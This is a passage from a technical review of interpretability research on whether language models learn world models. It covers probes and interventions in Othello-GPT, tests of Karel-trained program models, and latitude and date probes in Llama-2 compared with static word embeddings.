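| Falls below 1% of its original probability (% of cases) | 5.8 | 1.5 | 7.7 | 0.8 |

The paper's abstract reports an effect about five to ten times stronger on the matching pattern. That roughly matches the results for the outer squares, but over all 60 squares the large drops were only three to four times as common. Even on the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of cases, so other parts of the network must support the same prediction.

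These neurons mostly identify legal moves from a board state that earlier layers have already computed. The trees describe those earlier layers less well, and the paper cites work by Jim Maar on global circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next without such rules. The evidence for local pattern matching is therefore stronger for how Othello-GPT chooses legal moves than for how it computes the board.

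The researchers also tested whether the model keeps a second copy of the board. After the sixth layer, linear probes classified the squares with 99.4% accuracy. The researchers removed the two directions that each square's probe relied on and trained a new probe, which scored 33%. They took this as proof that the board representation is unique. But 33% is suspiciously low, since always answering "empty" would be right for about 47% of squares. Unless the score weights the three square states equally, the second probe may have been poorly trained. The test also covers only linear copies in one layer.

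### Different routes to the same board

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead compares a model's predictions after different sequences. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should accept some continuation after one that it rejects after the other. Neither test requires access to the model's activations.

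Three short Othello games illustrate the tests. In each, White moves next.

| Moves so far | Black discs | White discs | White's legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3 F3 F4 | D4, E3, E4, E5, F4 | D5, F3 | D3, F5 |
| F4 F3 E3 | D4, E3, E4, E5, F4 | D5, F3 | D3, F5 |
| E3 D3 C4 | C4, D4, E3, E4, E5 | D3, D5 | B3, B5, F3, F5 |

The first two games reach the same board in a different order. A model that accepts D3 after one but rejects it after the other fails the first test, even if its most probable move, F5, is legal both times. The third game leads to a different board. F5 is legal there too, so checking F5 doesn't distinguish the boards, but checking B3 does. Sometimes checking a single move isn't enough to distinguish two boards, because they can allow the same next moves and differ only in what is legal later.

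The model trained on random games did well on these tests, and the one trained on championship games did not. According to Cao and colleagues' summary, the championship model would predict a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. Replacing a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. The difference probably comes from the training data. Li and colleagues had far fewer championship games than random ones, and good players avoid most of the positions that random play reaches.

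The 2024 paper also tested models trained on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always produced valid routes between two points. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' answers contained streets that do not exist, some of them physically impossible. The models also became much less reliable when forced to take detours. So a model can give good directions on ordinary trips without a coherent map of the city, just as the championship model can play mostly legal moves without treating identical boards alike.

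### Learning new tasks about the same board

A model might pass both tests on next moves and still make little use of the board for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by training models further on small new tasks. A small dataset leaves many possible answers open, and a learner's tendency to favour some of them over others is its inductive bias. If a model has learned that the board determines everything else in Othello, it should favour answers that depend only on the board.

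For each new task, Vafa and colleagues gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the model on a small sample. Suppose the sample labels the game E3 F3 F4 with a 1. A model that relies on the board should also give a 1 to F4 F3 E3, which leads to the same board, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. They repeated this with many random labellings and computed two scores. One measures how consistently the model gives the same label to games that lead to the same board. The other measures how well it avoids systematically giving the same label to games that lead to different boards. A perfect score is 1, and an uninformative model gets 0.

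They tested the transformer, which is the design behind GPT-type models, and four other network designs that process a sequence by updating a running summary. "Untrained" networks start the new tasks with random parameters.

| Design | Same board, untrained | Same board, trained on Othello | Different boards, untrained | Different boards, trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
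| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Training on Othello helped every design except the transformer treat identical boards alike, but it made all five worse at telling different boards apart.

Vafa and colleagues found that the models tended to group boards with the same legal next moves. When they fine-tuned a model to predict the whole board, the predicted board often had some discs wrong but the same legal moves as the real one. Next-token training rewards this grouping, because a disc that doesn't affect the legal next moves doesn't affect the next prediction either, although it may affect later moves.

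The test gives evidence about which information the model would rely on when learning something new. A linear probe's accuracy doesn't show this, because the probe may find several kinds of information in the same activations. The test's result also doesn't depend on how the researcher labels the discs, whereas Li and colleagues' linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white instead of "mine" or "yours".

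However, the score for different boards may be too strict. It treats two boards that differ in one disc as no more alike than two that have almost nothing in common. A model that represents the board square by square will have similar activations for nearly identical boards, so it will tend to give them the same label. For most real questions about Othello, such as who has more discs, this would be an advantage. Still, Vafa and colleagues found that models with better scores were also better at learning three such tasks, including which player has more discs, so the scores measure something useful. The models they tested may also have been weaker than the original Othello-GPT. The paper gives the share of top predictions that were legal as about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another.

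### Orbits without Newton's law

In their best-known example, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. It did so almost perfectly, even for solar systems it had not seen. Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, but Newton explained them with a force, F = G·m₁m₂/r², that applies to many other problems. The researchers wanted to know whether the transformer had learned Newton's law or only how to predict orbits.

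The researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true forces as training data, and its predictions were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that matched its answers. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's formula every time.

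That comparison is less fair than it looks, because the transformer may have had no way to learn the masses that the comparison model was given. A planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, and the simulation left out the pull of planets on each other, so a planet's mass could show up only in the sun's slight wobble. The positions were rounded to steps of about 0.014 times the distance from Earth to the Sun, and a planet like Jupiter moves the Sun by only about 0.005 times that distance.

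This can't fully explain the failure, because the model also failed within our own solar system, where each planet's mass stays the same and the model could have learned how the force changes with distance along each orbit. The results are good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the underlying law, but weaker evidence about what this model could have learned from more informative data.

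### Two sets of rules in one model

If Othello-GPT were only a collection of shortcuts for one game, a model trained on two games might need two separate collections. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models with Othello-GPT's design on pairs of games, using 20 million matches of each game. One pair combined standard Othello with NoMidFlip, in which only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour. If Black traps three white discs in a line, all three turn black in Othello, but the middle one stays white in NoMidFlip. Another pair combined Othello with DelFlank, which removes trapped discs and allows any move next to one of the player's own discs.

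Linear probes could read the board in both games. Chawla and colleagues used the directions from one game's probes to edit the model's representation of the board in the other game. This changed the model's predictions nearly as effectively as using that game's own directions, even for DelFlank, whose rules are very different. The model apparently uses much the same representation of the board for both games.

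They also trained a model on Othello together with a copy of the game in which every square had a different, randomly assigned token. The two sets of board directions looked unrelated, but after the best rotation of one set, their similarity was 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0.68 for randomly shuffled directions. Applying a single rotation to the activations at any layer except the last made the model continue an ordinary game with the right moves in the other game's tokens. The model had learned the same structure for both games.

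Many sequences of moves are legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. To see how the model handles these sequences, Chawla and colleagues looked for the parts of it that distinguish the games. Neurons in the fourth layer write information mainly about squares where the two boards differ, and an attention head in the fifth layer passes it on. The researchers then steered these parts towards one game or the other. Of the probability the model gave to moves that are legal in only one of the games, Othello's moves received 48% without steering, 68% with steering towards Othello, and 1% with steering towards NoMidFlip. Steering a different attention head in the fifth layer had no effect.

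One would expect this of a model that separates the board state from the rules. But the separation has limits. A long sequence of moves that is legal in both Othello and DelFlank almost always comes from an Othello game, because only about 19 of 20 million random DelFlank games would still be legal in Othello at move 10. On such sequences, probes read the Othello board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. The model had mostly stopped representing the DelFlank board, which was unlikely to apply, although steering an early layer towards DelFlank restored part of it.

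Chawla and colleagues trained each model only once, always on equal shares of two games. Their results are therefore better evidence of what such a network can learn than of how models handle the many overlapping subjects in ordinary text.

### How often the model breaks the rules

Li and colleagues' error rate of 0.01% measures how often the model's most probable move is illegal, while the 7.1% that Cao and colleagues reported for late in the game measures the total probability the model gives to illegal moves. Suppose four moves are legal, and the model gives each a probability of 24% and spreads the remaining 4% over illegal moves. Li and colleagues would count no error, because the most probable move is legal. But a program that picks moves according to the model's probabilities would pick an illegal move 4% of the time.

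Cao and colleagues also combined this probability across moves, giving a 7.1% chance of at least one illegal move by move 58. The caption of their graph reads as if 7.1% applied to move 58 alone, but the curve is cumulative, according to their appendix. The average chance per move is only about 0.13%, since 1 − 0.9987⁵⁸ is about 0.07.

When Othello-GPT played 1,000 games against itself by sampling moves from its probabilities, it made an illegal move in 115 of them, or about one in nine, even though it follows the rules very reliably from one move to the next.

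The researchers also examined the model's activations when its input contained an illegal move. They took computer-generated games of random legal moves, replaced one move in each with an illegal one, and trained a linear probe on the activation at that move. On new games, the probe told legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A second probe classified moves as legal or as one of three violations: placing a disc on an occupied square, trapping no discs, or making a move that only the opponent could legally make. It was right 78% of the time. They did not test an untrained network for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of this accuracy comes from training.

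Another of their tests examined more directly how the model updates the board. They found 1,000 moves that flip exactly one disc and compared each with another legal move from the same position that doesn't flip that disc. The board probe's score for who owned the disc differed between the two moves by about 14 on a logarithmic scale, a factor of roughly a million in the odds. The model clearly distinguishes moves that flip a disc from moves that don't, but either a general rule or a large set of narrow ones could produce this result.

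### Whether local rules can make up a world model

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Chawla and colleagues use "world model" for any internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state behind the data. Othello-GPT has a world model by that definition, no matter how it computes the board. Others expect a world model to include a general account of how the state changes, which would also help with new tasks.

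Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that Othello-GPT understands the state of its small world. They start with a sceptical comparison to a climate model, which may produce jet streams that an expert can detect in its output even though none of its variables represents a jet stream. The board may be present in Othello-GPT only in this sense.

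Beckmann and Queloz give three reasons to think otherwise. The model stores the board in a simple linear form that matches how a player would describe it. The directions for neighbouring squares lie near each other, so the representation partly mirrors the layout of the board. And editing the representation changes the predicted moves to fit the new board. They concede that the arrangement of the directions may partly come from the probing method, and that they did not test whether the model uses it.

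The argument from editing is the most convincing, because it shows that the model relies on its representation of the board when it predicts moves. But all three arguments concern the finished representation. The output of neuron 421, a guess about B4, C4 and D4, has the same linear form that a general rule's output would have, so finding a linear representation doesn't show that the model computed it with general rules.

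Beckmann and Queloz distinguish tracking the state of the world from a higher level of understanding, in which a model replaces separately stored facts with a compact mechanism that connects them. They argue that simple heuristics and more sophisticated mechanisms coexist in the same model. If Lin and colleagues are right, then on this account Othello-GPT tracks the state of the board but falls short of the higher level.

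Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, reaches a similar position using a different definition of understanding. He holds that a system understands something if it contains an internal model that captures real regularities, supports reliable predictions, and can be related to its subject in a stable way. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and a system that only memorises has none. Freeborn uses Othello-GPT as an example of a system that learns a hidden model of the game from moves alone. But he argues that deep learning systems generally have a "fractured" understanding, spread over many fragments that each work locally instead of following from a few principles.

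Vafa and colleagues take the same fragments as evidence against a world model. They cite Lin and colleagues' findings to support their view that the Othello models rely on heuristics rather than on the board when they learn something new. A rule about A4, B4 and C4 doesn't cover the same pattern one row down, so the model must learn each case separately and may get rare cases wrong. Someone who knows the rules of Othello could play on a ten-by-ten board straight away, but a list of rules for particular squares wouldn't cover the extra squares.

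Othello's board is so small that the number of rules alone can't settle whether Othello-GPT applies general rules or many local shortcuts. There are exactly 960 patterns, counting every line of opposing discs, in any direction and of any length, that a move to one of the 60 playable squares could trap. A network with 2,048 neurons in each layer has room for all of them. If it learned them all, it would identify the legal moves correctly in every position, including those no game can reach, so nobody could tell from its moves whether it used these patterns or a programmer's rule. This may be why Li and colleagues' edits worked so well on impossible boards.

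A complete list of local rules would therefore be a world model of Othello for the purpose of predicting moves, though it could not be extended to a larger board. An incomplete list would produce more errors on rare patterns, such as lines of five or six trapped discs, than on common ones, whereas a general rule would handle both equally well. A simple way to tell which of these two Othello-GPT has learned would be to sort the illegal moves in Cao and colleagues' 115 faulty games by how often the relevant pattern occurs in training.

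## Robot positions in a model trained on programs

Bender and Koller argued that a model can't learn meaning from text alone, and gave Java code as an example. Jin and Rinard tested this claim on a much simpler programming language in *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023). They trained a language model on programs that steer a robot around a grid, then probed its activations for the robot's state after each command. They repeated the experiment with longer programs and more detailed probes in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024). Both versions include a new way to check whether the probe computes the robot's state itself instead of reading it from the model's activations.

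### A program and its missing states

The language is Karel, which Stanford University developed in the 1970s to teach programming. A robot stands on an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles and markers. Jin and Rinard kept five commands. `move` takes the robot one square forward unless an obstacle is in the way, `turnRight` and `turnLeft` turn it on the spot, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove a marker on its square. There are no loops or conditions, so each command leads to exactly one new state. Here is a made-up program for a robot that starts facing north, with no obstacles nearby:

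| Command | Position relative to the start | Facing |
|---|---|---|
| `move` | 1 north | north |
| `turnRight` | 1 north | east |
| `move` | 1 north, 1 east | east |
| `turnLeft` | 1 north, 1 east | north |

The training text gives the grid before and after the program runs, along with the four commands, but not the three states in between. Each text contains five such pairs of grids for the same program, with one token per square.

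For the 2024 version, Jin and Rinard trained a GPT-type model with 350 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 texts containing programs of 6 to 10 commands. They gave it new pairs of grids and had it write programs by always choosing the most probable next command. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs turned all five starting grids into the right final grids.

Tracking the robot would help with this task. If the robot is one square short of its destination and facing it, the next command is probably `move`.

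### Better probes and better programs

At each command, Jin and Rinard averaged the activations over all layers and trained probes to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle was directly ahead. The score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies. They define the "current" state as the one after the command that the model is about to write, so the probes have to predict one command ahead even for this state.

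For the first half of training, only about 10% of the model's programs were correct. At one point it answered every test with nine `pickMarker` commands. Probe accuracy was erratic in this period, because a probe has little to learn when the programs are nearly all alike. In the third quarter the programs became more varied, but only 25% were correct by the end of that quarter, and probe accuracy reached its lowest point. Program correctness and probe accuracy both improved in the last quarter. By the end, the linear probe scored 63.2%, a probe with one hidden layer 79.1%, and one with two hidden layers 82.3%.

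Over the second half of training, probe accuracy accounted for 82% to 90% of the variation in the share of correct programs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because these figures come from about ten snapshots of one model, and any two things that improve during training will correlate.

The model could not simply have memorised the states from its training texts. Every training program had at least six commands, so the texts never gave the state after one to five commands as an output. Yet the probe with two hidden layers identified the robot's direction 87% of the time after three commands and 88% after six. The linear probe identified direction more often after six commands (60%) than after five (52%), which suggests that the model also recalled some outputs.

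### Changing what the commands mean

The activations might contain only the starting grids and the commands so far. A probe trained on the correct states could then learn to run the program itself. Control tasks, which train a probe on random labels, can't rule this out, because even a probe that could run programs would fail to predict states that no program produces.

Jin and Rinard therefore kept the programs and the activations but changed what the commands mean. One alteration swaps the two turns. The other scrambles all five commands: `turnRight` now moves the robot forward, `move` and `putMarker` turn it left, and `turnLeft` and `pickMarker` turn it right. The same four commands then produce different states:

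| Command | Turns swapped | All commands scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| `move` | 1 north, facing north | at the start, facing west |
| `turnRight` | 1 north, facing west | 1 west, facing west |
| `move` | 1 north and 1 west, facing west | 1 west, facing south |
| `turnLeft` | 1 north and 1 west, facing north | 1 west, facing west |

They trained new probes to predict these altered states from the original activations. If the activations hold only a list of commands, a probe should learn the altered meanings as easily as the true ones. If they hold the true states, the probe has to convert those into the altered ones. This conversion is fairly easy when the turns are swapped, because the robot's new path is usually a mirror image of the original, and much harder when all commands are scrambled.

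| Probe | True meanings (%) | Turns swapped (%) | All scrambled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The drops show that the true states are easier to extract from the activations than the altered ones, but not how much of the 82.3% is due to the model, because a powerful probe may still compute part of the answer itself. Attributing the drops to what the model learned also requires assuming that the altered states are no harder to work out from the commands than the true ones, and that the activations contain no other clues to the true states.

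In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) later criticised their own experiment on two points. The two marker commands affect neither position nor direction in the true language, but they become turns in the scrambled version, so the probe has more changes to track. The prompt also contains the final grids, which show where the true program leads. The activations could therefore carry information about the true states even if the model did not follow any of the commands.

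An appendix to the 2024 version suggests that the final grids mattered. Jin and Rinard replaced them with empty grids and made the model read a given program instead of writing its own. For the state after the last command read, the drop in accuracy from swapping the turns shrank from 1.7–4.5 points to 0.1–0.7 points. Scrambling the meanings still lowered accuracy by 5 to 15 points, but that comparison involves the harder task.

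### A fairer comparison

Let A(X, Y) be a probe's accuracy when the model was trained on programs with meanings X and the probe has to predict states under meanings Y. With T for the true meanings and F for the altered ones, the effect of training on the true meanings is

A(T, T) − A(F, T).

Measuring this directly requires training a second model on texts in which the commands have the altered meanings. The test that needs only the original model measures A(T, T) − A(T, F). Jin and Rinard pointed out that this can't overstate the effect as long as A(T, F) is at least as large as A(F, T). If the alteration only swaps two equally common commands, A(T, F) and A(F, T) should be equal, because renaming the commands turns one experiment into the other.

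They repeated the experiment with random programs and replaced the final grids with copies of the starting grids. In the main test, `move` and the two turns swapped meanings. For states after 6 to 10 commands, which had appeared as outputs in the training texts, accuracy dropped by about 12 points with one hidden layer and 15 with two. For states after fewer than 6 or more than 10 commands, which had never appeared as outputs, it dropped by about 4 and 7 points, respectively. Swapping only `move` and `turnLeft`, which fits the renaming argument exactly, gave nearly the same results.

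This is better evidence that the model's training contributes to the result, not just the probe, including at unfamiliar program lengths. It also shows that raw accuracy can mislead, because the probes scored higher on the unfamiliar lengths (about 52% and 58%) than on the familiar ones (48% and 51%), even though the part that can be credited to the model was smaller.

Swapping only the two turns produced no clear drop. Jin and Rinard attribute this to the mirrored states being too similar to the true ones. That is plausible, but it also means the result depends on choosing an alteration that changes the states enough.

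### States the robot has not reached yet

Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict the state one and two commands ahead. The baseline in the last row uses the true current state as its prediction.

| Probe | Current state (%) | One command later (%) | Two commands later (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
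| No change | 100.0 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

Only the probe with two hidden layers beats the baseline, and only for two commands later. But the baseline has the advantage of using the true current state, which no probe predicts perfectly, and the baseline's accuracy falls much faster than the probes'. In the 2023 version, the robot's true current direction could be used to predict its direction two commands later at most 40.7% of the time. When a linear probe got the current direction right, it predicted the later one with 61.0% accuracy.

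So the activations contain information about states that the model's commands have yet to produce. Jin and Rinard took this as a sign that the model represents what it is going to write. The final grids shown in the prompt offer a simpler explanation for at least some of this information. In the 2023 version, the model's programs averaged only 1.6 commands, so a state one or two commands ahead was often the final one, which the model could represent without having planned the commands to reach it.

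### Shorter programs than in training

The model's programs were also shorter than those it had learned from. In the 2023 version, the model's programs averaged 1.6 commands, compared with 2.5 for the training programs, and 96.4% of the model's programs were correct. In one example, the model used two fewer commands, partly by leaving out a left turn followed by a right turn. Jin and Rinard argued that a model that only repeated the statistics of its training text would write programs of the same length as those in the text.

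That doesn't follow, because a model that always writes the most probable next command can favour short programs as a result of learning the statistics well. Random programs contain many commands that cancel out, and any particular long program is rare, so the most probable program for a given set of grids tends to be short. The model also didn't always prefer the shortest solution. It never wrote a program of exactly three commands, and added a useless `putMarker` whenever it would otherwise have done so.

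The high share of correct programs is harder to explain by copying, but a model can write correct programs without reliably predicting what they do. Jin and Rinard discuss an experiment by Austin and colleagues on a model with 137 billion parameters. With 80 attempts per task, it wrote at least one correct Python program for about 60% of the tasks, but it predicted a program's output only 29% of the time. Austin and colleagues concluded that it had learned little about what programs mean. Jin and Rinard replied that further training might improve its predictions, and that their own probes had read the same activations that their model used to write programs. The two rates are also not directly comparable, because the model had only one attempt at predicting each output.

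### Whether the model uses the robot's state

None of these experiments edited the robot's state in the activations to see whether the next command changed. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Rinard says the results are consistent with the model using its internal picture of the robot, but that the experiments "are not designed to answer" whether it does. Jin adds that the programming language was very simple and the model relatively small.

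Karel is also easy to learn in that each command always follows the same rule. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* found that models learned which expressions mean the same in artificial languages where meaning never depends on context, but did worse in languages where it does. Real programs have variables whose values change and may depend on information that isn't in the text. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) gives the example of a branch that depends on a random number or an external service. At such a branch, a model can't compute a single next state and has to track several possible ones.

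### Variables in Python and other code

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) trained a model on short programs that assign values to variables. The model did well at the task, but the best linear probe recovered only 30.87% of the variables' values and 8.90% of complete program states. Swapping activations between runs suggested that the model tracked only the variables it needed for the answer. Tang and colleagues found something similar in models asked about the contents of boxes. Tracking the whole state is more useful for a model trained on Karel programs, because the robot's position and direction affect which commands should come next.

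*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested four current code models on real Python programs, focusing on cases where the model gave the wrong value for a variable. For three of the models, a probe found the right value 2.8 to 3.7 times as often as guessing among ten possible values would. But many of these values already appear in the prompt, and guessing among those is right about 31% of the time. The probe did not clearly beat that rate for any of the four models.

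The researchers then steered the activations towards the value the probe had read. In the model with the clearest results, this corrected 49% of the errors, but steering towards a wrong value corrected 33%. Steering towards wrong values corrected some errors in every model, so the method could not establish that the models used the value the probe had read.

Probes gave a better result on simpler Python programs, in which the model has to follow a variable through several changes. When six models made mistakes on these, probes recovered the right value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing among the candidates would. Code models can thus carry information about a value they fail to give. However, the right value was often the model's second choice, and the probe never did better than the model's output scores, so it revealed nothing that wasn't already available from the outputs.

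*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) probes models that edit software over many steps and checks the results by retraining its probes on randomly permuted labels. Jin and Rinard's method of altering the commands' meanings would be a stricter check, but it is harder to apply to real code because, as they note, it requires knowing what the training text would have looked like if the commands had meant something else. Renaming the five robot commands is enough to produce that text, but nobody knows how the Python code on the web would have differed.

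## Places and dates in Llama-2, and how much word co-occurrence explains

Some of the things that ordinary text describes have exact coordinates, so researchers can check a probe's answers even without a rulebook like that of Othello or Karel. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract "an actual map of the world" from Llama-2, a family of open models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They took their results as evidence that such models learn more than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, later ran the same kind of probe on static word embeddings and recovered a good part of the map.

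### A map and a timeline

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names with known positions or dates. For the world map, they kept places whose Wikipedia pages had at least 5,000 views in three years. For the timeline, they took the 350 most famous people who died in each decade between 1000 BC and AD 2000. They gave the model one name at a time and saved the activation at the name's last token. They then trained a linear probe on these activations to predict the latitude and longitude or the date, and tested it on other names from the same list.

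The score, R², compares the probe's squared errors with those of always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always predicts ȳ scores 0, and a worse probe scores below 0. The table gives results from the layer 60% of the way through the model.

| List | Names | Predicted | 7B | 13B | 70B |
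|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | coordinates | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | coordinates | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | coordinates | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| New York Times headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

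The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes with a hidden layer did hardly better than linear ones. Asking the model for the location before giving the name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores. The smaller Pythia models scored clearly worse. Gurnee and Tegmark attributed this to the Pythia models being trained on 300 billion tokens, compared with two trillion for Llama-2.

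Gurnee and Tegmark did not run their probes on an untrained network or on static embeddings as a baseline, so these scores alone do not show how much of the map requires a language model.

### Leaving out a country

Gurnee and Tegmark raised another objection themselves. Llama-2 might have a separate direction for each country, which marks a place as Brazilian or Japanese without encoding where Brazil or Japan is. A probe trained on true coordinates could learn to assign each direction the coordinates of its country's center, in which case the map would come from the probe rather than the model.

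To test this, they trained probes with one country left out and then had them place the names from that country. For this they used a score called proximity error. For Lyon, say, it is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to the real Lyon than Lyon's own predicted position is. Guessing at random gives 0.5. They did the same with states, boroughs and periods of time. These are the results for the largest model:

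| List | Group left out | Error with the group in training | Error with the group left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | a country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | a state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | a borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | a century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | a decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | a year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

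The error for countries more than doubled but stayed well below 0.5. When a country was left out of the probe's training data, the probe tended to put it in the right direction from the centre of the map, but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model represents positions and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They conceded that labels for other regions could have the same effect. If the model had a label for "Scandinavian", for example, the probe could use it to place Norway near Sweden. The results for dates look better, but most of the centuries left out fall between two that were in the probe's training data, and people who lived a few decades apart share much of their vocabulary.

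### Cities placed by newspapers

In *muddles about models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had little doubt about the paper's results but rejected its conclusion. The paper's first version had stated that conclusion more strongly, using the phrase "literal world models". Marcus wrote that nobody needs a large language model to discover that Dallas and Austin often appear in sentences about Texas, and he pointed to older programs that had already inferred geography from text.

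*Language Encodes Geographical Information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009) studied 50 large American cities using between 31,000 and 43,000 paragraphs from each of three newspapers. Latent semantic analysis counted how often each word occurred in each paragraph and compressed the counts into a vector of 300 numbers per word. Two cities get similar vectors if they appear alongside similar words, even if no paragraph mentions both. A second program then arranged the cities on a plane so that those with similar vectors lay close together.

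Depending on the newspaper, the positions on this plane correlated with true longitude at 0.29 to 0.61 and with latitude at 0.32 to 0.44. When 28 students from Memphis marked the same cities on a sheet of paper, their average positions correlated at 0.81 and 0.83. The newspaper map is crude, and Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledged that their method cannot distinguish a map from its mirror image. But the method built the map without using true coordinates, whereas a probe uses them and can therefore supply geometry that the vectors lack.

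*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) compared language models with static embeddings by training probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. Linear probes were off by 3,447 km on average with Word2Vec's static vectors, 3,077 km with BERT-large and 4,498 km with GPT-2. Shuffling the coordinates among the cities raised the errors to about 7,000 km. With a hidden layer in the probe, Word2Vec did best, at 2,612 km. Liétard and colleagues concluded that the language models had no clear advantage, though larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than smaller ones.

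Gurnee and Tegmark knew of this result and attributed it to model size. The largest model tested had 345 million parameters, about a two-hundredth as many as the largest Llama-2. The difference in size explains why Llama-2 might score higher, but it doesn't tell us how well static embeddings would score on the new lists.

### Static vectors for the same names

Barenholtz filled this gap for places worldwide and historical figures, using the original split of names into training and test sets. He represented each name by the average of its words' static vectors, so the vector for "Columbia University" is halfway between those for "Columbia" and "University". With three standard sets of embeddings, linear probes reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. For Llama-2-7B, he got 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death, close to the published scores.

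By this measure, static vectors recover more than half of what the probe finds in Llama-2. Barenholtz also looked at which words make this possible and found that names of eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", while names of western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue". None of these words gives a place's coordinates, but many correlate weakly with longitude.

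An averaged vector can't distinguish London in England from London in Ontario, so Barenholtz also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own static vector. Each vector is trained to predict both the words around links to its article and the articles it is linked with. The table covers only the 89% of places and 63% of people that have such a vector.

| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
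|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec words, averaged over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The article vectors are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2 at predicting year of death. They match Pythia's R² on coordinates, but their median error is twice as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent lower it as much as a great many small mistakes. Pythia evidently puts most places fairly near their true positions and some very far away, while the article vectors are moderately off for most places.

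Barenholtz grants that the comparison favors the article vectors. Each vector is already tied to the right place or person, which Llama-2 has to infer from the name. The vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the lists. He offers them as proof that fixed associations can support most of the probe's performance once the place or person has been identified.

Probes on the vectors that enter Llama-2's first layer, averaged over a name's tokens, did about as well as probes on ordinary static embeddings. Probes on later layers scored higher, and that gain comes from computation in the layers.

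### What country labels can explain

A high R² for coordinates need not mean a map. Suppose a model knows which country each of four cities is in and nothing else, and a probe predicts the average latitude of that country:

| City | True latitude | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 59.9 | 64.75 |
| Tromsø | 69.6 | 64.75 |
| Nairobi | −1.3 | −2.65 |
| Mombasa | −4.0 | −2.65 |

The four latitudes average 31.05, and their squared deviations from that average add up to about 4,593. The squared errors of the predictions add up to about 51. R² is therefore 1 − 51/4,593, or 0.99, even though the probe puts Oslo and Tromsø, which are over 1,000 km apart, at the same latitude.

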